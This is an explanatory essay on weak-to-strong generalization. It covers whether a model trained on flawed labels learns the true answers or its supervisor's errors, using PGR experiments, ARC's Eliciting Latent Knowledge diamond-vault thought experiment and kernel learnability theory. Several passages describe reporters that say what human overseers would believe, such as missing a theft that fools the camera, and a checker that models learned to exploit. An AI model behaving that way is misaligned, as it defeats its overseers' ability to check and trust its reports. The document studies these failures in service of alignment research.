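# Whether pretrained representations favor the intended target or the supervisor's error pattern

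## Two functions a model could learn from flawed labels

Developers teach a language model a task by training it on labeled examples. The labels come from a supervisor, either a person (the overseer) or a weaker model, and supervisors make mistakes. The model being trained, called the student, may learn to give either correct answers or the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. Which of these it learns, and why, is a central question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

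In a hypothetical example, a student learns to judge claims from an overseer's labels. The overseer marks 1,000 claims true or false, each an answer to some question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used this format for mathematics problems and common misconceptions. Half of the claims are true. The overseer marks 100 confidently worded false claims as true and labels the rest correctly. People do have this weakness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reported that assertive wording distorts how human annotators rate the errors in a model's output.

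Each claim x has a correct label f*(x), which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The overseer wants the student to learn f*, the intended target, but gives each claim the label g(x). The error pattern is the difference e(x) = g(x) − f*(x), so g = f* + e.

| Kind of claim | Number | f* | g | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, any tone | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False, plain tone | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
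| False, confident tone | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) base their theory of weak supervision on the same split into target and error, without assuming that the errors average to zero.

Both f* and g are definite rules that a student could apply to new claims. On a fresh batch with the same mix, a student that learned f* is always right, and one that learned g is right 90% of the time. A developer who can test only against the overseer's labels sees the opposite ranking, with g at 100% and f* at 90%. A student can also land between the two by learning only part of e.

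### Random and systematic error

Suppose a second overseer is also 90% accurate but errs only through lapses of attention, which are equally likely on every claim. If p is the probability of a lapse, the average label for claim x over many readings is p + (1 − 2p)f*(x). Here p is 0.1, so the average is 0.9 for true claims and 0.1 for false ones. As long as p is below one half, rounding the average label recovers f* exactly. A student can still memorize individual lapses, which may reduce its accuracy, but nothing in a new claim indicates whether the overseer would have mislabeled it. Random error therefore gives the student no second rule to learn, though it does mean that learning f* takes more labels.

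More labels from the first overseer only make g clearer, because the average label for a confident false claim stays at 1. Many real tendencies fall between those of the two overseers. Someone who falls for confident false claims 70% of the time gives them an average label of 0.7, which still rounds to the wrong answer. At 30%, the average rounds to the right answer, although a student that outputs probabilities would keep some of the bias.

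Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, formally defined this distinction for reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker grades the answers a model writes and training reinforces those that pass. They define random noise as error that, given the true verdict, does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic error as error that depends on both. When they trained models on decimal sums, moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python" drove performance to near zero, because the models learned to write Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The distinction between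 the two kinds of error also applies to a student trained on a fixed set of labels, but the collapse does not carry over directly, because that student cannot search for answers that the checker wrongly passes.

RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, provides a clear case with fixed labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had every label checked by hand and judged about 10.5% of them wrong. The collection includes placeholder pages reading "image not available", which belong to no category, but most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 that carried some other label. The classifiers had learned to treat these pages as advertisements and did so even where the labels departed from that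 rule. Errors elsewhere in the collection also follow a pattern. Of the 3,878 documents labeled as letters that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. Larson and Leach add that software for finding label errors works poorly here because it typically flags labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, and the model has learned to reproduce the erroneous convention with high confidence.

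Errors in human labels are likely to follow patterns. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the ways people introduce systematic error into training. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes individual annotators' tendencies from ambiguity in the items and from a single person's inconsistency over time.

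### What the student brings to the labels

In the confident-tone case, the function g matches all 1,000 labels and f* matches 900, so a student that simply fits its data as closely as possible learns g.

But the student has already been pretrained, which for a language model means being trained to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. During pretraining the network develops internal features, and it computes a long vector of them for each input x, called the representation φ(x). Wen and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so later training mostly has to draw them out.

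Fine-tuning continues training on the labeled examples and adjusts the network's weights, which changes the representation. A simpler procedure freezes the network and trains only a linear head, a list of weights w with one entry per feature, whose output is the weighted sum w·φ(x). Theorists like linear heads because their behavior is much easier to analyze, and they are a fair but limited guide to fine-tuning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that set the pattern for later experiments, reported similar trends under both procedures. On a subset of its language tasks, however, training with true labels gave an average accuracy of 72% for linear heads and 82% for fine-tuning, so the frozen features did not hold everything the tasks required in a form that a weighted sum could use.

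An example with two features shows how a representation can affect whether a model learns f* or g. The first feature is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, and the second is 1 for a confident tone and 0 for a plain one. The head outputs "true" when the weighted sum of the features exceeds one half, so weights of 1 and 0 give f*, and weights of 1 and 1 give g. If a confident tone has a value of 0.1 instead of 1, the head can still express g, but it needs a weight above 5 on tone instead of above 0.5. Training that starts from small weights takes longer to reach such a value, and a penalty on large weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, may prevent training from ever reaching it. If the tone feature were large and the truth feature small, the head would learn the overseer's error first. The mathematics of kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are, gives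 exact rates of learning.

One network can represent both functions at once. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. Its sources include the pretrained features, the network's architecture and the training algorithm. In the strict sense, the term applies when the training set happens to contain no confident false claims, so f* and g fit every label equally well and differ only on later inputs. When the training set does include the supervisor's errors, f* fits the labels less well than g, and the student learns f* only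 if the bias in its favor outweighs the misfit. More data can reduce the influence of that bias. Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite training data, simply fitting the labels should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) reviews a Bayesian theory of learning in which a simpler, less accurate model can be favored over a more complex and accurate one. The paper presents this as a hazard, because human values are complicated and the simple alternative may be dangerous. In the confident-tone case, the same tendency would help the student learn truth despite the errors in its labels, provided that truth without the exception for tone is the simpler rule given the student's features.

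### The standard experiment

An experimenter needs the true answers to find out which function a student has learned, but these are missing for tasks that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues worked around this by using tasks with known answers and having a small model supervise in place of a person.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label fresh examples that it did not train on.
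3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels only. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when the labels are right.

The experimenter then tests all three models against the true answers. Burns and colleagues did this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, though by very different margins, and the researchers named this outcome weak-to-strong generalization.

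Their yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Wen and colleagues supply realistic end points. They asked people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The answers were perfectly consistent with one another but only 60% accurate, while a language model given true labels reached 80%. If a student given labels of the same quality as the human answers reached 72%, it would gain 12 of the 20 points between those two accuracies, for a PGR of 60%. PGR is zero when the student is no better than its supervisor, 100% when flawed labels work as well as true ones, and negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

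Two students can have the same PGR even if one has copied less of e. In this illustration, the supervisor gets 40 of every 100 examples wrong and the student gets 28 wrong. The student may have corrected 12 of the supervisor's errors and added none, or it may have corrected 20 and added 8 of its own, in which case it copied less of e. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the student's answers separately on the examples the supervisor got wrong. PGR also becomes unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

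Researchers still use both the design and the measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student and had AI agents try to raise the PGR. On chat preference data, the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for people tuning earlier methods by hand.

### Supervising models that know more than their overseers

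The question matters most where nobody can supply the true labels. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which its overseers cannot check for safety or for faithfulness to their instructions. If the student learns f*, flawed labels are enough to bring out what it already knows. If it learns g, it is reliable only where its overseers are, yet it passes every test they can write. Developers cannot tell which it learned by measuring accuracy, so they have to predict how the training will generalize, which is how *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the problem. *Learning Theory*, a companion agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, starts from the same difficulty. Infinitely many functions can fit a training set and differ elsewhere, and inductive biases determine which of them a model learns. The agenda calls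 for researchers to understand and measure the factors that shape learning, then use them to control it.

Small models are an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. Today's students may have learned many of the tasks from human writing during pretraining, which makes the right answers unusually easy to elicit. A large language model can also copy human errors more readily than a small model's, because its training data contains an immense amount of human opinion but few examples of a small model's characteristic mistakes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may stand out more to a model than truth does. A student with such features could learn to report what a human would conclude (a "human simulator") more easily than to report what it knows (a "direct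 translator"). Experiments with small supervisors may therefore understate how likely imitation would be with human overseers.

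## The argument that imitating the overseer is simpler

A student can learn to imitate its overseer even if the overseer never mislabels a training example. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known argument for expecting this. The report centers on a thought experiment.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the current camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People rate predicted footage, and the system searches for action sequences whose footage they would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the raters can judge them only by the footage. They would give the same rating to a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing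 fake as to a plan that protects it.

To predict the footage correctly during such a theft, the predictor has to represent the theft somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and they call the problem of training a network to report it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They have no formal definition of "knowledge", but informally, a network knows a fact if its computation depends on that fact in a way that improves its predictions.

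The obvious method adds a reporter, a second output head that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on situations where people can be sure of the answer, for instance because the AI operating the vault is weak and any tampering is clumsy. They hope it will generalize to situations that people cannot judge. In the notation above, g equals f* on every training example, so the error pattern e appears only outside the training set.

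Christiano and colleagues compare possible reporters by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which each variable depends probabilistically on a few others. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whichever of the human's values fits its location. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give identical answers throughout training, but once a plan fools the camera, they disagree about whether the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

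Christiano and colleagues deliberately set labeling errors aside. They expected careful labeling to make errors very rare and reasoned that a training method that favors the translator on perfect labels would also tolerate a few bad ones. For example, a learner that needs only 10,000 examples to find the translator can cope with error rates well below one in 10,000. They considered the inductive bias the harder problem.

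### The case from description length

One possible inductive bias is a preference for functions with short descriptions. In an essay from earlier the same year, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose the model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. A good model of the world includes the people in it, so specifying a human simulator might take only 1,000 more bits, enough to pick out the part that predicts what a labeler will write down. A direct translator needs rules that connect the model's variables to the meanings of words, which might take 10,000. If each extra bit halves a function's prior probability, the simulator's prior probability is 2^9,000 times the translator's.

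Data can overturn even that lead. Suppose developers add correctly labeled examples that would fool a person, and the simulator gives each correct label a probability of one in 1,000 while the translator is nearly certain of it. Each example then reduces the simulator's advantage by about 10 bits, so around 900 of them cancel it. Labeling errors that the simulator predicts have the opposite effect, each increasing its advantage by about 10 bits at the same odds.

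This version of the argument relies on the predictor already containing a model of people. Christiano dropped that assumption in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let ω be the footage and q a question. Let s be a course of events described in the human's terms, and s′ a course of events described in the AI's. In slightly simplified notation, the two reporters are:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

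IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

P(s | ω) is what the human's model implies about events given the footage, and P′(s′ | ω) is what the AI's model implies. The function Answer turns a belief in human terms into a reply. The first reporter needs the human's model of the world, including how events look on camera. The second needs c, the map from the AI's description of events to the human's. The two reporters share everything else, so the first is simpler only if c takes more bits to specify than the human's model.

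Imitating the overseer could be simpler than translating directly from the predictor, because the human's model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the direct translator may keep growing. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. A direct translator must store the full cell pattern of every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules that people use to describe how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a program that imitates the people is shorter than the direct translator.

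Christiano was not confident that real cases work this way. A map from the AI's model to the human's already pins down much of the human's model, so the bits used to specify c may be partly offset by bits saved in describing that model. Many machine learning researchers had expected the opposite result. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano recalls seven years of conversations in which a large fraction of the optimists expected that some strategy would get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. On that view, honest reporting is the natural thing to learn because the predictor already understands the situation.

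The human simulator is a function that reasons from the footage without using what else the predictor has worked out. It misses the theft for the same reason that a guard watching the screen would. The argument does not require the reporter to want anything, though the name "human simulator" can suggest one that wants to please people or hide something from them. A reporter that reasoned from the footage very differently from a human could fail on the same cases. Training a reporter to have better motives would therefore not address the problem, which is where the reporter gets its information.

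### Replies and counterexamples

A function that copies human reasoning also copies human mistakes, so it should do poorly on labels that avoid those mistakes. One way to get such labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label what happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software vulnerabilities. An observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will fit the operator's labels badly.

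Christiano and colleagues respond with a reporter that uses the human's concepts but does the best inference it can with them, instead of copying human reasoning, so it checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It misses an attack only when the predictor misses it too, and in those cases the direct translator is also wrong, so no training example now favors the translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when the system finds an attack that depends on physics missing from the human's model, such as a harmless-looking pattern of memory use that corrupts the camera's data.

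AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the simulator would then reason with the improved concepts, and people might still be unable to understand some attacks. Christiano and colleagues doubt that explanation can always keep up with prediction given similar resources. They compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might take far more resources to train.

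Careful inference takes a lot of computation, so developers could penalize reporters for computation time. The simulator has to run inference in the human's model for every question, while the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This advantage may grow as predictors get larger. The counterexample is a huge predictor with easy training questions. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, looking up an everyday fact may mean combining a great many of them, and working out the answer from the footage may be quicker. Some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are hopelessly hard, but both reporters can fail at these, which gives the translator no advantage. The penalty would favor the translator if the training questions were hard to answer from the footage but quick to look up in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues had no reliable way to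 produce such questions, but they did not rule it out, and they found this approach much more promising than those they had considered earlier.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for the computation behind every variable it reads. A predictor that simulates events in order computes that a robber has taken the diamond before it computes the final frame of footage. The translator can therefore stop early, whereas the human simulator has to wait in case a clue appears on camera. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond indefinitely, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter that stops as soon as either fact settles its answer will finish sooner than the translator and wrongly report that the diamond is safe.

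In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes several that looked for traces of a human model inside the reporter. A simulator must contain something like a description of how people think, so a second network that reads the reporter's activations should predict other human behavior more easily, and training could penalize the reporter for that. ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers but has internals so scrambled that another network cannot reuse them. Scrambling adds length and running time. But if simulation needed far less of these than translation did, the scrambled version still needs less, and it avoids the penalty.

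Checking answers for consistency across many situations may work better against the simulator. Suppose a harmless-looking action raises the chance of camera tampering to 49%, while the vault's chance of stopping the robber stays at 1%. People can see the action but do not know what it does, and they think tampering and a successful defense are equally unlikely. The footage shows a safe diamond about half the time. When it does, the simulator assigns equal probability to the two explanations, so it reports each about 25% of the time. It reports both together only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if they were independent. The translator reports them as independent events, at 49% and 1%. A strong negative correlation between the two would therefore be a sign of simulation. A more elaborate reporter could learn to fake the expected correlations, but it would have to work out where the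 human's model is wrong, and Christiano and colleagues say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive.

These counterexamples only have to be possible. In ARC's method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. The results show that none of these penalties guarantees a direct translator, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training finds a simulator. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some strategy works in every case.

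### Short, fast and easy to learn

So far, "simpler" has meant either having a short description or needing little computation. A third meaning matters more directly for training. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this third sense, a function is simple if gradient descent can reach it quickly and from few labels, starting from pretrained features.

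ARC's work sometimes treats the first and third meanings as interchangeable. Christiano and colleagues' sample code for penalizing complexity sums the squares of the reporter's weights. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* likewise treats gradient descent as regression with a penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values. The size of the weights stands in for the number of bits, but the two can differ greatly.

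In a small example, a representation has 4,096 independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A linear head starts with zero weights and learns from plentiful data by taking small steps that reduce the squared error. The table gives the approximate number of bits needed to specify each function, excluding the few bits for the general rule. It also gives the time the head takes to remove a given fraction of its error.

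| Function to learn | Description | Computation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of one feature | 12 bits | 1 multiplication | 1 |
| A sum of all 4,096 features with arbitrary 16-bit weights | 65,536 bits | 4,096 multiplications | 1 |
| The value of one feature, stored at a hundredth of its size | 19 bits | 1 multiplication | 10,000 |
| Whether exactly one of two features is +1 | 24 bits | 1 comparison | Never |

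The weighted sum takes more than 5,000 times as many bits to describe as the single feature, yet the head learns both at the same speed. Shrinking a feature to a hundredth of its size adds only about 7 bits, to describe a weight 100 times larger. But training then takes 10,000 times as long, because the gradient is 100 times weaker and each change to the weight has 100 times less effect on the output. No weighted sum can express the last function, so a linear head never learns it, although fine-tuning the whole network might create a feature that does.

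The same gap can arise between the direct translator and the human simulator. Christiano's figure of 10,000 bits assumes that the reporter must supply the translation into human terms. If pretraining has produced a feature that tracks whether the diamond is there, most of that translation is already in the network's weights, and the reporter only has to find the feature. The linear probes of Mallen and colleagues, which recovered correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones, suggest that this can happen. But pretraining on human writing could equally produce a feature for what people would say. Christiano and colleagues note that as language models become harder to understand, it may be unclear whether their words express what they represent as true or merely predict what a human would say. With a pretrained network, both reporters may therefore need few additional bits, and the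 original count does not show which is easier to learn.

Computation time doesn't settle the question either. The heads in the second and third rows of the table both run almost instantly, and the one that needs more arithmetic trains faster. A penalty on running time could change which function training favors, but ordinary training of a fixed network includes no such penalty, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its weights are.

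One of the prize proposals came close to the third meaning. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a screen showing a safe diamond goes up in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal would penalize such sudden changes in answers whenever the predictor's internal state has changed only a little.

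A linear head with small weights already favors functions that change gradually, because its output can differ between two inputs by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance between their representations. It therefore cannot give very different answers to inputs that the network represents in nearly the same way. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the representation only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. The translator would then be the more abrupt function. Some predictor could work like that, but researchers can check whether a particular network does by comparing its representations.

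The reporter that training produces can also depend on the order of training, which a comparison of finished reporters by length or speed would leave out. Another proposal would train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, in the hope that the first is a direct translator and each later one needs only a small update. This resembles the common hope that a model honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, unrelated way of modeling the world. Extending the translator to cover it might take one large addition, and adding a simulator for the new part could be easier.

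Simplicity in the first sense, description length, is hard to test because no algorithm can find the shortest description of every function. An experimenter can measure ease of learning from fixed features by training two linear heads on the same representation, one on the correct answers and one on the overseer's, with inputs that include cases where the overseer is wrong. The experimenter then compares how many labels or training steps each head needs to predict its own set of answers equally well on new inputs. Kernel theory can predict much of the result from the features and the two sets of answers. The result applies only to the model, layer and task tested, and fine-tuning can change it.

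## How a kernel's spectrum decides what is learned first

Kernel regression theory predicts how many labels a linear head needs to learn a function such as f* or e, given the features and the mix of inputs.

### From a linear head to a kernel

Let h be whatever function generates the labels, so h = f* if the labels are correct and h = g if they come from a fallible supervisor. The head trains on n inputs x_1 to x_n with labels y_j = h(x_j). Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimize

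Σ_j (w·φ(x_j) − y_j)² + δ|w|²

The first term is the squared misfit to the labels. The second penalizes large weights, with a strength δ called the ridge. When δ is close to zero, the head uses the smallest weights that fit every label exactly, if its features make an exact fit possible.

The best weights are always a combination of the training inputs' representations. Any part of w at right angles to all of them would add to the penalty without changing a single fitted label. The head's output for a new input x is therefore a weighted sum of the inner products φ(x)·φ(x_j). The kernel is the function K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), which measures how similar two inputs are in the representation, and the solution is

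ĥ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, K is the n-by-n table of similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and y is the list of labels. The learned function depends on the features only through their inner products, so two models whose representations differ by a rotation learn the same function.

The formula is linear in the labels, so a head trained on g = f* + e is exactly the sum of two heads trained on the same inputs, one on f* and one on e. We can therefore study f* and e separately.

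### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

An eigenfunction ψ_i of the kernel is a function that the kernel merely rescales. Multiplying it by the similarity to x and averaging over all inputs x′ gives back the same function times a number, the eigenvalue λ_i:

E_x′[K(x, x′)ψ_i(x′)] = λ_i ψ_i(x)

By convention, each eigenfunction has an average square of 1, and the average product of any two different eigenfunctions is zero. Any function the features can express is then a sum of eigenfunctions, h(x) = Σ_i v_i ψ_i(x), with coefficients v_i = E[h(x)ψ_i(x)]. We call v_i² the power of h in eigenfunction i, and the powers add up to the average of h².

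In the simplest case, the features are independent and each equals +a_i or −a_i with equal probability. The eigenfunctions are then the features' signs, and the eigenvalues are a_i². A feature stored at a hundredth of the usual size has an eigenvalue of 0.0001 instead of 1, which is why it takes 10,000 times as long to learn.

The overseer who falls for confident false claims provides a less obvious case. Let t be +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and let c be +1 for a confident tone and −1 for a plain one. Suppose that all four combinations are equally common and that the eigenfunctions are 1, t, c and the product tc. Then

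f* = ½ + ½t

e = ¼ − ¼t + ¼c − ¼tc

The overseer's error can be stated as one short rule, "false but confident", but it is a mixture of four of the kernel's eigenfunctions, each carrying a quarter of the error's power. Half of that power lies in 1 and t, which also make up f*, so in this case no choice of eigenvalues can completely separate the error from f*.

Eigenfunctions need not match concepts that people have names for. Suppose true claims tend to sound confident, so that t and c have a correlation of 0.6, and the representation contains only these two features at equal size. The eigenfunctions are then proportional to t + c and t − c, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. Truth and tone each have 80% of their power in the first eigenfunction, so the head first learns what they have in common and needs more labels to tell them apart. The spectrum depends on the inputs as well as the model.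 If the developer collected all four combinations of truth and tone in equal numbers, the correlation would vanish and both eigenvalues would be 1.

### The threshold between learned and unlearned

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the average error of kernel regression for any kernel, any distribution of inputs and any function h. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave a shorter derivation of equivalent formulas and wrote them in a form that is easier to interpret.

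Everything depends on one number, the threshold κ. It is the only positive solution of

n = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ

The equation rarely has a neat solution, but its right side falls steadily as κ grows, so a computer can find κ by trial and error. Canatar and colleagues wrote it in terms of the product nκ. With a little algebra, their version becomes

nκ = δ + Σ_i λ_i(1 − L_i), where L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

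This form explains why a threshold exists even without a ridge. Eigenfunctions that the head has not yet learned still contribute to the similarity between inputs. Their combined eigenvalues act like an extra ridge and hold back the learning of everything else.

The learnability L_i of eigenfunction i is the fraction of its coefficient that the head recovers, averaged over training sets. If h contains v_i ψ_i, the average learned function contains L_i v_i ψ_i. Learnability is 0.5 when the eigenvalue equals κ, 0.91 when it is ten times κ, and 0.09 when it is a tenth of κ.

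The average squared error on new inputs, measured against h itself, is

E = [Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + γσ²]/(1 − γ), where γ = Σ_i L_i²/n

The sum measures the part of h that the head has missed, and σ² is the variance of any random noise in the labels. Dividing by 1 − γ increases the error because, in a finite sample, the unlearned part of the labels partly resembles eigenfunctions that the head can learn, and the head fits those eigenfunctions instead. An eigenfunction with an eigenvalue of zero has the same effect on the rest of the learning as random noise.

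At any number of labels n, eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues have higher learnability, a pattern called spectral bias. As n grows, κ falls, and eigenfunctions cross the threshold in order from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Neither κ nor the eigenvalues depend on h, so this order doesn't either. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar cutoff for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. Directions with large eigenvalues converge, while those beyond the cutoff are barely learned.

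Simon and colleagues also proved a conservation law. Without a ridge, the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to n, so each new label adds one unit to share among them. They illustrated this with ten points on a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the function to learn. The learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks. Increasing one eigenvalue can only raise that eigenfunction's learnability and lower the others'. Features that help a student learn the truth from few labels must therefore leave other functions harder to learn.

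The conservation law holds exactly for every training set, but the error formula gives an average over training sets, and its derivation assumes that the kernel's features are independent Gaussian variables. Although real data violate that assumption, Canatar and colleagues found that the formula closely predicted the error on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs, even with only a few labels. With so few labels, the error varies widely around the average from one training set to another.

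### An example with three groups

Suppose a kernel has one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1, and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, so the eigenvalues in each group add up to 1. With no ridge, solving for κ at three training set sizes gives the following learnabilities.

| Labels | κ | Top (λ = 1) | Middle (λ = 0.1) | Bottom (λ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
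| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.00027 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The conservation law holds in each row. With 5 labels, the top eigenfunction receives 0.7 units, the middle group 1.9 and the bottom group 2.4. The bottom group receives the most, but its share is divided among so many eigenfunctions that the head learns almost nothing about any one of them. With 100 labels, the head has nearly finished learning the top eigenfunction and the middle group, so about 699 of the next 700 units go to the bottom group.

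Suppose f* is one of the middle eigenfunctions and e is one of the bottom ones. With 100 labels from the supervisor, the student recovers on average 91% of f* and 9% of e. With 800, it recovers essentially all of f* and 79% of e. How far the student's answers are from the truth also depends on the size of e. If e is instead the middle eigenfunction and f* the bottom one, the student with 100 labels recovers 91% of the supervisor's error and 9% of the truth. The same formulas apply in both cases, so the truth has an advantage only if the representation gives it larger eigenvalues.

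Simon and colleagues note that an eigenfunction's learnability grows at a rate proportional to L_i(1 − L_i), so it grows fastest when the eigenfunction is half learned. Learnability plotted against the logarithm of the eigenvalue is an S-shaped curve that shifts toward smaller eigenvalues, without changing shape, as labels are added. In the example, the curve's midpoint lies between the top and middle groups at 5 labels, between the middle and bottom groups at 100, and below the bottom group at 800. The preference for the middle eigenfunction over the bottom one is therefore strongest at intermediate numbers of labels. It is small at the start, when the head has learned little of either, and disappears once the head has learned both.

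Training on a very small set can be worse than not training at all. With 5 labels generated by a bottom eigenfunction, the error formula gives an error of 1.2 times the function's own power, so a head that always outputs zero would do better. The trained head does worse because it fits the labels with a mixture of easier functions.

Simon and colleagues thought their formulas might be useful for AI safety. They suggested constructing a problem that tests whether a kernel learns the function its designers want or an undesirable but "simpler" alternative.

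### Task-model alignment

Real functions are rarely single eigenfunctions, so predicting which of two is easier requires knowing how each one's power is distributed. Canatar and colleagues sort the eigenfunctions from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and define the cumulative power C(k) as the share of a function's power in the first k of them:

C(k) = (v_1² + … + v_k²)/(v_1² + v_2² + …)

When the curve rises early, most of the function lies in eigenfunctions the head learns quickly. Canatar and colleagues call this compatibility between function and kernel "task-model alignment". If one function's curve is above another's at every k and both have noise-free labels, the first function has lower error relative to its own power at every number of labels.

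On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, kernel regression learned to tell 0s from 1s with far fewer labels than it needed to tell 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s. MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, also had similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power curves. Eigenvalues alone therefore do little to predict whether a task will be easy for a model to learn.

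When two curves cross, the ranking can depend on the number of labels. In the three-group example, let function A have 60% of its power in the top eigenfunction and 40% in one bottom eigenfunction, and let function B lie entirely in one middle eigenfunction. For heads trained on noise-free labels, the error formula gives these errors, each as a fraction of the function's own power.

| Labels | Function A | Function B |
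|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 800 | 0.09 | Below 0.001 |

With 5 labels the head is closer to A, because it has learned most of A's main component, but with 100 labels it is much closer to B. A supervisor's rule with a broad habit and a rare exception might resemble A, and the head would learn the habit long before the exception. So f* can be harder to learn than g at one training set size and easier at another.

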